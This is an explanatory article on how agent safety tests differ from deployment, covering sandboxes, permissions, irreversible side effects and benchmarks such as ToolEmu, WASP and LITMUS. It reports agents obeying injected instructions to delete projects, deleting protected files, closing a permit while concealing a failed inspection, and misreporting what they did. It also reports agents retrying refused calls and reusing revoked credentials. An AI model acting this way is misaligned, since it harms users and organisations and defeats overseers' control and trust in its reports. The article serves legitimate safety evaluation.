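# The simulation-to-reality gap in agent safety testing: permissions, irreversible side effects and sandbox containment

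## Agents, permissions, side effects and sandboxes

The simulation-to-reality gap in agent safety testing is the difference between how an AI agent behaves, or what its actions cause, in a test environment and in deployment. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results. The test environment consists of the files, tools, accounts, data and simulated people that the agent encounters during an evaluation. Deployment means real tasks with real accounts and data. AI companies and government institutes run these evaluations to find out what damage an agent might do before anyone connects it to a live system, and they simplify the test environment to keep the evaluation harmless. Two common simplifications bear directly on safety. Test environments often lack the detailed access rights of a real organisation, and an agent's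 actions in them seldom have lasting consequences.

### The agent loop

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as a system that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. In its example, an agent filing an expense claim transcribes photographs of receipts, picks out the amounts and vendors, and submits them through the company's expense software. The software flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap, so it asks the user for permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then uses the policy to continue. At each step the model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request that a program or service carries out.

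Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment that determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach. An evaluation usually keeps the model but replaces some or all of the other parts, so its result applies to that combination.

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records in its database and email the customers affected. The agent searches for likely duplicates, compares names and addresses, merges the pairs that match and sends the emails. Its account can also delete whole tables, including all the customer records, although the task doesn't require that. The company can restore the database from a nightly backup, but it can't recall the emails.

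### Permissions and side effects

A permission is a machine-enforced right of one identity to perform one kind of action on one resource. For example, the agent's account may update rows in the customer table. Authorization, by contrast, means that the responsible person or organisation allows the action. In the customer-records task, the account has permission to delete the table, but nobody at the company has authorized a deletion. The principle of least privilege would reduce this mismatch by granting only the permissions the task needs, for only as long as it needs them. In this task, those might be permissions to read and update one table and to send from one mailbox, all expiring when the merge is finished.

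Some products also let users control individual actions. In Anthropic's applications, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that an agent can read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. When an action needs approval, the user decides whether to authorize it just before the agent would take it.

A side effect is any change that an agent's action causes outside its own context, the text it is working with. The term covers intended changes as well as mistakes, so merging two customer records has a side effect whether or not the merge is correct, and so does sending an email. Side effects differ in how reversible they are. If the agent wrongly merges two customers' records, an administrator can restore last night's backup, but whatever the staff have entered since will be lost. Sending an email is an irreversible action, one whose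 effects nobody can undo, or only with prohibitive effort or expense. A follow-up apology is compensation, meaning that it offsets the first email without restoring the situation before the customer read it.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Claude itself classified the calls and Anthropic could not tell whether some of them acted on simulated systems. The sampling also gives heavy weight to long jobs with hundreds of small file edits, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the share of tasks that include at least one irreversible step may be well above 0.8%, and the customer-records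 task is certain to include one.

### The two jobs of a sandbox

A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, processes, networks and credentials an agent can reach. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical arrangement. The model and Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, both stay outside the sandbox. When the model requests a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox, where it runs with limited access to other systems and data. If the command is destructive, it damages an environment the tester can discard.

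Testers need the sandbox to protect the real world from the agent and to serve as a substitute for that world. The boundary provides the protection and the test environment inside it serves as the substitute, but the same design decisions determine both.

The two jobs conflict because protection cuts actions off from their consequences, which are part of what the tester wants to reproduce. In the simplest safe version of the customer-records task, the tester fills a disposable database with fifty invented customers. A mock tool, which returns plausible answers without performing the real action, replaces the email service and reports every message as sent. The agent's account gets full rights, since nothing in the sandbox is worth guarding. These choices make sense for protection, but they produce a company where no customer writes back in confusion and no access rule refuses a call. The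 loss is only partial, because the tester can still check the mock tool's log for messages sent to the wrong people. But the tester can't learn from the log how the agent would have reacted to an angry reply.

Loosening a sandbox's restrictions brings back the danger they were meant to contain. AISI built its toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran Python code securely but kept the agent from the internet or the file system, which ruled out many of the tasks AISI wanted to test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July 2026, when the institute deliberately left internet access open for realism.

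Greater fidelity, meaning a closer match between the test environment and deployment, does not always make a test less safe. A tester can run the company's actual database software and access rules inside the sandbox on invented data, and a call that the rules refuse harms nobody. Setting this up takes labour, which probably does more than danger to explain why permissions are missing from test environments. A tester cannot reproduce effects on people outside the sandbox in this way, and can only simulate them or cause them for real.

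### From robots to language models

Roboticists met this problem decades earlier. Evolutionary robotics breeds robot controllers by trying out many candidates and keeping the best. In the 1990s, some in the field suggested that careful validation and a proper treatment of noise could overcome the known pitfalls of simulation. To test this, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulation of a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, described in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) cites speed and safety as reasons to use simulation, and *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) adds that evaluating every candidate on a physical robot takes elaborate set-ups and a lot of time. The 2013 paper defines the reality gap as the difference in performance between the simulation and the real device.

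The resulting errors are systematic because optimisation exploits the simulator's mistakes. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) notes that robots evolved in simulation tend to become finely tuned to the simulator, including where it differs from the real world. One early remedy was to add noise, and the 2007 review reports that too much noise works better than too little because it favours general solutions. Domain randomization extends this idea by varying friction, mass, lighting and sensor error widely during training, with developers hoping that real conditions will fall within the range.

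*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two gaps that older usage conflates. The "reality gap" is the difference between the simulated and real environments, and the "performance gap" is the difference in how well a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) does in each. The paper notes that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, since a robust policy can transfer despite the differences. The same holds for agents. A safety result can still be correct if the test environment was crude, and a detailed environment can still mislead if it omits the one feature the agent's behavior depends on.

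The analogy has limits, because friction, contact and batteries are hard to simulate for robots, whereas a tester of software agents can often run the same program the agent will use in deployment. The people, access rules and stakes are harder to copy.

### Test and deployment as two decision processes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry the robotics framework over to language-model agents. They describe test and deployment as two Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. Its parts, together with the observations through which an agent learns about its situation, look like this for the customer-records task:

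| Part | Plain meaning | In the customer-records task |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the situation at one moment | Database, backup, customers' inboxes, the account's permissions |
| Observation | The part of the state that reaches the agent | The text that the search, merge and email tools return |
| Action | What the agent can do next | A tool call, such as merging two records |
| Transition | How an action changes the state | Two records become one; a message reaches an inbox |
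| Reward | The value of the outcome | In the test, a grader's mark; in deployment, benefit or harm to the company and its customers |

Call the simulated process Mₛ and the real one Mᵣ. The same policy π runs in both. Liu and colleagues define the gap as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π),

where ψ is one evaluation metric, computed once in simulation and once in reality. Suppose ψ is the share of runs in which the agent emails only the right customers. A result of 98% in the test and 90% in deployment gives a gap of 8 percentage points. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value of such a difference, but for safety the sign matters: with this metric a positive gap means that the test made the agent look safer than it is.

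The formula is hard to use in safety work because measuring ψᵣ for table deletions would mean waiting for them to happen. Testers must usually reason from the parts instead, but averages over the parts can mislead too. Aljalbout and colleagues measure the gap in dynamics by comparing simulated with real transitions and averaging over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. An action that an agent takes once in ten thousand runs hardly changes that average, and deleting the customer table should be about that rare.

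Each part of the process, including what the agent observes, can differ between test and deployment. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when users wrote in Chinese instead of English. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in values in the user's language where the program expected English.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested several parts at once by applying 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 tool-use tasks and running 21 models on them. Typos and paraphrases in the observations lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Failed or garbled tool responses, which disturb the transitions, lowered it by roughly 30%, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed lowered it by roughly 40%. The models were small, mostly between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, so these percentages are weak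 evidence about the strongest current agents. The difference between the kinds of disturbance is more useful, because it suggests that varying the wording of a test misses the changes that lower accuracy more.

Liu and colleagues' scheme has no separate entry for permissions or irreversibility, but both fit within it. If the test offers no tool for deleting tables, the gap lies in the set of actions. If the tool exists and every call succeeds, the gap lies in the transitions, because in deployment a properly restricted account would be refused and the state would not change. The permissions themselves are part of the state, and an agent with administrative rights may be able to change them. Authorization enters through the reward, because a deletion that the permissions allow looks like any other successful call until someone scores it as a violation.

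AgentRobustBench shows that a test can include permission errors without testing whether an agent respects permissions. In one of its disturbances, the agent's first tool call returns HTTP error 401 or 403, which means the server has rejected the caller's credentials or forbidden the request. The benchmark treats the error as temporary and gives full credit to a model that retries with the correct tool. This is reasonable for testing reliability, since credentials do expire. But in a real company, a 403 commonly reflects a standing decision to deny the account that action, and an agent that treats every refusal as a temporary fault will keep attempting what it isn't allowed to do. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model on disturbed tasks and found that it closed about 27% of the transition gap, though its training hadn't included such errors. They suggest that the model had learned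 to retry more persistently, which is an improvement only if the refusal was a temporary fault.

Irreversibility enters mainly through the transitions. In deployment, some actions lead to states that the agent can't reverse, whatever it does next. With a mock email tool, that kind of transition never happens because the test has no inboxes. Testers also restore a clean copy of the environment between runs, but this matters less than it may seem, because the agent can't trigger the reset and testers can still make a deletion permanent within a run. Leaving side effects out of the reward does more harm. If the grader checks only that the duplicates are gone at the end, an agent that emailed three hundred wrong customers scores the same as one that emailed none.

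### The survey's diagnosis

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, survey research on agent security, mostly from 2022 to 2025, and name the same two omissions. They write that static benchmarks frequently abstract away "granular permission boundaries and irreversible side-effects", which widens the simulation-to-reality gap. They add that current tests tend to use short tasks and so miss errors that build up over a long run, and that results shift with small changes to the prompt or the environment. Irreversibility deserves separate attention because, as they explain elsewhere in the survey, defences that detect and correct problems during an interaction come too late against a malicious tool that does permanent damage in a single execution.

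Xu and colleagues' diagnosis is a judgement about a tendency, and they do not count how many benchmarks leave out permissions or lasting effects. Their catalogue contains exceptions, including a test of web agents in enterprise settings that lets the agent ask a human for guidance, and a test of access control over medical data. The literature they review ends in 2025, so their diagnosis does not cover environments built since then.

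They ask specifically for full logs that let others replay every run exactly, realistic sandboxes that contain side effects, and repeated testing as models and conditions change. These requests conflict more than the survey suggests. Making a sandbox realistic makes it harder to contain side effects. Exact replay helps an investigator reconstruct one agent's run, but the log holds responses only to the calls that agent made, and a different model will soon make a call with no recorded response.

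Xu and colleagues also want evaluators to measure how much security restrictions reduce task utility, the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes. In the customer-records task, the company could require a person to approve every email, which would probably stop a mass mailing to the wrong people. But this would also require hundreds of approvals, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, so the restriction could slow the work and still let a bad message through.

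## How test environments imitate real systems

Suppose the agent in the customer-records task decides that the quickest way to remove the duplicates is to delete the whole customer table and build a new one. The result depends on whether the delete tool is connected to a real database, a small program that keeps track of a simulated one, or another language model that makes up a reply. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sort test environments into five levels of fidelity, from recorded logs to live services. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them.

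### Five ways to answer a delete call

In the least realistic tests, the model makes no tool calls. The tester shows it the log of an earlier run, such as one in which an agent deleted a database table, asks whether the run was safe, and compares its answer with a human label. R-Judge is a collection of 569 such logs. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o judged 74.4% of them correctly and that most other models did little better than guessing. Recorded logs are easy to reuse, but they test only whether a model recognises danger. In several benchmarks covered by the same review, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

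At the next level, a second language model simulates the database. Given a description of the delete tool, it generates a plausible reply, such as a confirmation that the table is gone. If the agent then searches for a customer, the second model should return no results, but only its own consistency ensures this. Another model then judges from the transcript whether the agent behaved safely.

Some testers write the replies to an agent's calls in advance instead. For *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), the researchers prepared replies for each task and refined them by hand, and a program picks the one that fits the agent's call. Agents that make the same call get the same reply, which makes them easier to compare. An agent that does something the researchers didn't foresee still gets one of the prepared replies.

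Mock tools with stored state keep a record of what the agent has changed. An ordinary program stores the state of the simulated environment and updates it after every call, so if the agent deletes everything in a table, the next search of that table finds nothing. The program can also flag any call to a forbidden tool, which lets the tester score the agent without relying on anyone's interpretation of the transcript.

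In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 1,072 scenarios of this kind. In one, an agent prepares a status update for a building permit. A summary lists every inspection as passed, but the source records show that the fire-safety inspection needs a second visit and that no supervisor has confirmed the closeout. The agent opens those records in its first turn. A simulated user, played by another model, keeps pressing the agent to move the work along. In the second turn the agent writes that it found no blocking discrepancy, and in the third it closes the permit. The program records a change of state and a forbidden call, and a judge model labels the episode unsafe.

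Across 12 models, an average of 47.1% of episodes ended with that label. GPT-5.4 expanded the scenarios, built the tools, played the pressuring user and served as the main judge, so a blind spot in that model could affect every stage. Jia and colleagues guarded against this with three further judge models and a human check of the verdicts. The 47.1% does not estimate how often agents misbehave at work, because each scenario was designed to provoke a particular failure.

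At the fourth level, the software is real. It runs in a container, a package that keeps a program's files and processes separate from the rest of the machine. The delete call runs against real database software, and the agent sees whatever that software returns, including error messages that nobody wrote for the test. Afterwards, a script inspects the database and the tester discards the container. A virtual machine, which imitates an entire computer, serves the same purpose for agents that use a mouse and keyboard.

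On a live service, a deletion removes real records. People who relied on those records may write in to complain, and the agent may read their complaints. Scoring is also harder because the tester can't control or see everything the agent changed.

The benchmark WASP tests whether web agents obey prompt injections. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) describe a closed environment with a clone of GitLab, a platform for developing software, and an open-source equivalent of the forum Reddit, both filled with pages scraped from the originals. One injected instruction tells the agent to delete the user's project, and an agent that obeys deletes a project on the clone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also calls the two websites simulated. WASP therefore belongs with the containers, and because it is the one example Li and colleagues give of a live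 benchmark, moving it leaves the live category empty.

### ToolEmu

The best-known emulated environment is ToolEmu, which dates from 2023. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to do most of the work that earlier testers did by hand. To test whether an agent might pay someone's rent into the wrong account, for example, a tester previously had to build a financial system, open fake accounts, set up a risky situation and read the transcripts.

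A test starts with a description of tools that have no working code. For a smart lock, the description lists one tool that searches the guest list and another that grants a guest access, either permanently or between two times. The test case adds a user instruction, such as letting Alice into the house on Sunday, and notes what the instruction leaves unsaid, what a good outcome would be and what could go wrong. GPT-4 also helped write the test cases. The full set has 144 test cases and 311 tools.

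When the agent calls a tool, the emulator writes a result consistent with a simulated house that has a lock. A second, adversarial version of the emulator sets up circumstances in which a careless action would do harm. An automatic judge then rates the whole run separately for safety and helpfulness. In one run, the user asked the agent to turn off devices to save energy during a trip, and the agent turned off the security system.

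People then checked the failures the judge had found and confirmed 68.8% as genuine real-world risks, according to Li and colleagues, who call the other 31.2% a false positive rate. That figure is more precisely the share of alarms that were false. It does not measure how many harmful runs the judge passed as safe, which matters more to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent.

GPT-4 failed in 39.4% of cases and ChatGPT-3.5 in 62.0%. A prompt telling GPT-4 to take care reduced its failure rate to 23.9%. Ruan and colleagues also scored a hypothetical agent that takes no actions, which had no failures and a helpfulness score close to zero.

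These models are long out of date, but the method has the same strengths and weaknesses today. An emulator, unlike a container, can cover a tool that nobody has built yet. But it returns what a language model predicts a database would return. If the real software has a quirk that makes a reasonable command disastrous, the emulator will probably leave it out. An emulated tool also enforces no permissions, although the model can output a made-up refusal.

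### Containers and operating systems

*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya and Wang, 2025) puts the agent in a container with a working command line, file system, web browser and code interpreter. Local copies of three web applications stand in for a company's file sharing, code hosting and issue tracking. Language models play colleagues and customers, some with bad intentions, whom the agent can message. The benchmark has 356 tasks. Vijayvargiya and Wang wrote 80, had GPT-4o produce variations, and checked each variation by hand.

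A script and GPT-4.1 each score every run. The script checks the final state of the files, databases and websites, and returns 1 if a specific harm occurred, such as the deletion of a protected file. GPT-4.1 reads the agent's reasoning and actions, so it can catch an agent that tried to delete the file but got the command wrong.

The scripts found harm in about 32–33% of the runs that reached the dangerous part of the task, while the judge found unsafe behavior in 51–73%, depending on the model. Much of the difference comes from failed attempts and harmful messages, which the scripts don't detect. However, in 6–9% of cases the judge called a run safe although the script had found real damage.

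In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a full operating system instead of in a container. They installed OpenClaw, an agent framework that people run on their own servers, on Ubuntu Linux and gave it 819 harmful instructions, made up of 117 basic ones and six disguised versions of each. If the instruction is to delete a protected file, for example, one program first makes sure that the file exists. After the conversation, a second program runs commands to check whether the file is still there, and a judge decides from that evidence whether it was deleted. Another judge sees only the instruction and the agent's closing reply, and decides whether the agent claims to have deleted the file. The first program then restores the file before the next test.

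With the basic instructions, the share of harmful operations carried out ranged from 40.64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 71.51% for DeepSeek-v3.2. In 8–10% of cases, the agent's reply didn't match what had happened on the machine. Sometimes the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. In about 3–5% of cases, the operation had gone through although the judge of the reply recorded no success. Zhang and colleagues describe these as agents refusing in words after acting.

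That description is probably too strong. Zhang and colleagues count an agent that agrees but never confirms that it has finished as having refused, so some of these agents may just not have reported back. Labelling errors may also account for some cases, since human annotators found 4% of the labels for replies wrong, about as many as the cases of hidden action. Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch can't be an artefact because only 2% of the machine-state labels were wrong, but an error in either label can create a mismatch. The overall mismatch is harder to attribute to these problems, and it is a good reason for testers to inspect the machine directly.

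### Why designers simplify

The most obvious reason to simulate a test environment is to save time. Li and colleagues cite figures of about 15 minutes for ToolEmu and about 8 hours for a real sandbox. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) spent roughly 1,440 person-hours on the 492 tasks in *RiOSWorld*, which run in virtual machines, or about three hours per task. They explain that a language model couldn't mass-produce such tasks because someone had to step through each one and check that the danger appeared.

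Task selection for the benchmark also favoured candidates in which agents often got into trouble over several runs. Some dangers were made easier to trigger because the agents of the time were too weak to reach them. These choices make the benchmark efficient, but its failure rates are a poor guide to how often the same dangers would catch an agent in ordinary use.

Testers also need to start every run from the same state, or the damage from one run will carry over into the next. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which uses working websites and household simulators, isolates tasks from one another for this reason. Resetting a mock tool takes one line of code, but resetting a real operating system can fail. Commands to set up or restore the machine failed in 2.85% of the LITMUS cases that people checked.

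Automatic scoring also favours simple environments, because the designer has to anticipate the possible outcomes. For a script that checks for a missing customer record, the designer must specify where the record was and every legitimate way it could have been removed. Vijayvargiya and Wang had to revise their scripts repeatedly after watching what agents did. In a mock database with three possible operations, the designer can list all the outcomes beforehand.

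Some tests would harm people if run on real systems. A test that tells an agent to harass a forum user needs a forum, and OpenAgentSafety uses local copies of websites to keep agents from posting on public platforms. Li and colleagues list unauthorised transactions and contracts among the legal risks of agents, and a tester who ran an agent on a live payment service could face the same liability.

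### Forty benchmarks compared

Li and colleagues collected 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They classified 34 as sandboxed, 4 as containerized, 1 as live and 1 as emulated by a language model. "Sandboxed" here covers any isolated set of tool interfaces, even mock tools that only change a variable and need no enforced boundary.

The count of realistic benchmarks, though already small, may be too high. Like WASP's, the classification of AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests, looks doubtful. Li and colleagues count it as containerized, but Evtimov and colleagues write that it never executes the agent's calls, and Zhang and colleagues also list it as simulated. LITMUS could raise the count, but it came out too late to be included.

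Twenty-six of the 40 test environments give the agent only a fixed, limited set of tools. If none of those tools can delete a table, the tester can't learn whether the agent would delete one. Li and colleagues also write that limited tools make it hard to tell a safe agent from a powerless one.

They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the results would agree. AgentHarm gives agents harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench puts agents under pressure to hit a performance target and counts how often they break rules to do it. To measure agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which works on rankings. Each of m benchmarks ranks the same n models from safest to least safe. Adding up a model's ranks gives its rank sum, and S is the sum of the squared distances between these rank sums and their average. Without ties,

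W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models in the same order, which puts the rank sums as far apart as possible. It falls to 0 when the rank sums are all equal because each model's good places on some benchmarks cancel its bad places on others. For m benchmarks, random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks.

Li and colleagues obtained W = 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time. GPT-5.4, for example, carried out only 4% of the harmful requests in AgentHarm but followed the injected instructions in every AgentDojo case. Grok 4.20 carried out 74% of the AgentHarm requests, the highest rate of any model, but followed the injected instructions in 40% of AgentDojo cases, the lowest rate.

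The statistic uses less data than "twelve models on four benchmarks" suggests. It covers only eleven models because one couldn't finish AgentHarm. Ten of the eleven scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. With the usual correction for ties, the rounded published scores give a W of about 0.19, which is still below the average for random rankings.

The disagreement could also arise because refusing a criminal request and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills, and a model that is best at one need not be best at the other. The check does show that a good result on one benchmark is no substitute for a result on another. It cannot isolate the effect of realism, because the four benchmarks also differ in the danger they test.

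### Security by incompetence

An agent can pass a safety test because it lacks the skill to complete a harmful task. In *WASP*, Evtimov and colleagues measured how often an injected instruction diverted the agent from the user's task and how often the agent then achieved the attacker's goal. Across the models and set-ups they tried, agents were diverted in 16–86% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 0–17%. Many agents began the attacker's task but couldn't navigate the website well enough to finish it, which a later abstract for *WASP* calls "security by incompetence".

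Agents often fail to finish the harmful tasks they start, but this protection disappears as they improve. OpenAI's o1 was the easiest model to divert, at 85.7%, and also the most likely to finish the harmful task, at 16.7%. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in RiOSWorld, where agents shown fraudulent account pages intended to take the risky action in 84.9% of cases on average and completed it in 20.5%. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. An agent that now navigates websites more reliably would close much of that gap without becoming more willing to do harm.

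An agent can sometimes complete a test task without encountering the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that in one of WASP's original tasks, the agent can post the comment the user asked for without reading the text that contains the injection. The attack success rate on that task may be low because the agent never read the injection. The researchers rewrote the task so that the agent has to read the text to choose the right comment.

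OpenAgentSafety has enough detail to separate these effects. The chance of unsafe behavior in a run is the chance that the agent reaches the danger multiplied by the chance that it acts unsafely once there. Vijayvargiya and Wang report the second figure and the share of runs that never got that far, usually because the agent failed at web navigation, logging in or using a tool. Multiplying gives the unsafe share of all tasks:

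| Model | Reached the danger | Unsafe once there (judge) | Unsafe among all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60% | 51% | 31% |
| o3-mini | 57% | 73% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 66% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 54% | 62% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 63% | 32% |

The middle column of percentages is the relevant one for a company that wants to know what an agent will do next year, after an upgrade. An agent as cautious as Claude Sonnet 3.7 but able to finish every preliminary step would behave unsafely in about 51% of these tasks instead of 31%, assuming it reacts to the remaining dangers in the same way.

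Counting attempts as well as completed harm deals with part of the problem. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* does this for WASP by counting any diversion from the user's task as a successful attack. For LITMUS, Zhang and colleagues instead chose mostly models that rank highly on a separate test of ordinary OpenClaw tasks, so that a low rate of harmful operations would be unlikely to result from general inability.

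### Does realism reveal more unsafe behavior?

Li and colleagues claim that it does. They compare OpenAgentSafety, where harmless-looking requests led to unsafe behavior in 50–86% of cases, with ToolEmu's failure rate of 23.9%, and conclude that the field's reliance on simple environments may produce dangerously optimistic estimates. (Vijayvargiya and Wang's 2025 paper gives the range as 57–86%.)

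The comparison doesn't support the claim. The 23.9% figure is for GPT-4 with the added safety prompt, the best result of any working agent in ToolEmu. Without that prompt, the figure is 39.4%. The OpenAgentSafety range excludes runs in which the agent failed before it encountered the danger. Counted over all tasks and all kinds of user, the unsafe share is 31–41%, so GPT-4's emulator result without the prompt falls within the range for real tools. The tasks, models and judges also differ, and any of these could explain any remaining gap.

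Other benchmarks suggest that simulated tools can produce failure rates as high as those on real systems, or higher. Agent-SafetyBench uses simulated tools, and its 16 agents behaved safely in only 30.4% of cases on average. The 47.1% from ForesightSafety-SAGE's mock tools is within the range of the LITMUS results from a real operating system. For prompt injection, 24–47% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4 in InjecAgent, where the tools are synthetic, while agents on WASP's working websites completed at most 17%. Realism can lower the measured rate because real software is harder to use, so an incompetent agent has more chances to fail before it does any harm.

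To isolate the effect of fidelity, a tester has to run the same tasks at two levels of fidelity and change nothing else. The two studies closest to this design involve robots and simulated bodies. *RT-Safe* (2026) ran 288 combinations of model and task twice, once in a simulated world that paused while the model was thinking and once in a world where people and objects kept moving. All eight models had more collisions in the moving world. About 84% of those collisions happened while the model was still working out what to do, which cannot happen in a paused world. The instructions for the moving world also encouraged shorter movements, and the agents did choose shorter ones, but if anything that should have made them safer. Most software tests also pause while the model is thinking. In the customer-records task, no colleague adds an order to an account while the agent is deciding whether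 to merge it, although in a working company someone well might.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three robot control policies in four matched settings, both in a simulator and on a real robot. In every setting, the policies ranked in the same order in the simulator as on the robot. Across the twelve pairs of results, the correlation was 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their level, so simulated rates of 5%, 10% and 15% would correlate perfectly with real rates of 40%, 50% and 60%. The levels did differ in these tests, and the paper concludes that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. One policy also made the same mistake in both the simulator and the real robot tests, knocking over an object before opening a drawer.

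If the same holds for software agents, a test environment is better suited to choosing between two agents than to deciding whether either is safe enough to deploy. Three policies on one kind of robot are limited evidence for this conclusion. A software version of the experiment would take fewer resources. It would run the customer-records task first on mock tools and then on a real database in a container, with the same instructions and scoring. RAS-Eval, one of the 40 benchmarks, can already run its tools both in simulation and for real, but Li and colleagues cite only an average attack success rate of 73.4% for it, which doesn't separate the two.

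## Permission boundaries that tests leave out

A test can run the customer-records task on a real database and still have unrealistic permissions, because the agent's account may have full rights. In a company, the database would check each call against rules written for the agent's account.

### The parts of a permission decision

Suppose the agent tries to merge customer record 4117 into record 2203. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, describe such a request by its subject, action, arguments, resource, environment and purpose. An agent's credential may also need to name the person it works for and the time it runs out, as in the design that *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes. For this merge, the details might be:

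| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The merge agent's own account |
| On whose behalf? | Priya, who manages customer data |
| For which action? | Merging two records |
| On which resource? | Records 4117 and 2203 in the customer table |
| Under which conditions? | Both records belong to the European branch, and the purpose is to remove duplicates |
| Until when? | Friday at 6 p.m. |

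Changing any row can reverse the decision. For example, the same merge should fail on Saturday, and so should a Friday merge of two American records.

Companies set permissions through general rules rather than a separate rule for every pair of records. Under role-based access control, permissions belong to a role such as "customer-data editor", and everyone with that role gets them. Attribute-based access control uses properties of the user, the resource and the circumstances, such as the branch or the time of day. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a resource decides who may use it. *LLMAC* (2026) notes that roles are simple to administer but work poorly when circumstances change, while attributes allow finer rules that are harder to manage.

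A program often carries its permissions in an access token, a piece of data that a service checks with each call. The token's scopes define what it allows, often in broad terms. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a user who lets an agent send one approved summary to Alice. If the system issues a token with the general scope "send mail" for this, the mail service will also accept a message to Bob. The service has checked the token correctly, but the token omits the user's limits on recipient and content.

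Delegation, in which one agent passes part of its authority to another, can also loosen a limit. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent with permission to buy one item hands the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Both helpers stay within their own limits, but the user ends up with two items. Withdrawing a permission early stops the agent's next read but doesn't affect the data it has already copied.

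An agent without its own account may work under its user's login and inherit all the user's rights. If a user who can export the payroll asks the agent to merge customer records, the agent can export the payroll too, although the task has nothing to do with it. The agent's calls to the database are also indistinguishable from the user's.

Broad permissions create the confused-deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to do something for them that it has permission to do and they don't. Suppose a customer who can't query the database replies to the agent's email and asks for the address of another customer with the same name. If the agent looks up the address and sends it, the database allows the query because the agent's account has permission to read addresses. Many prompt injections work the same way. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) lists the confused deputy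 among the privilege risks that security researchers have long studied.

### What test environments use instead

A simple test environment leaves out most permission checks. The agent gets a fixed list of tools and one account with full rights. Every well-formed call succeeds, the account never expires, and no step requires approval. The list limits which tools the agent can use but not which records it can use them on, so an agent with a merge tool can merge any two records. For a similar reason, *AC4A* (2026) argues that permissions should apply to resources instead of tool calls.

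Surveys and system papers suggest that such flat environments, with no differences in access, have been the norm. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) lists role-based access among the company needs that evaluations usually overlook. It names IntellAgent as an exception whose tasks require the agent to check a user's identity and refuse access to other people's information. *Beyond OAuth* (March 2026) reported that no existing benchmark directly tested authorization for a particular task, and adapted AgentDojo to build one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (September 2026) still called evaluations of authorization underdeveloped.

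An agent with full rights never needs to ask for access, and none of its calls fail for lack of permission. The tester therefore can't learn whether it would ask for access, ask for too much, or look for a way around a refusal. An agent that already has an administrator's rights also has no reason to use an administrator's password left in a file. The agent may also read the whole customer table just to compare two names. The tester could find that in the log, but a grader that checks only the final database will miss it.

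Permission expiry needs a separate test. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* sketches one where database queries before minute 45 must succeed and a query at minute 50 must fail because access has been revoked. In a harder version, the agent has stored its old credentials and tries to reuse them.

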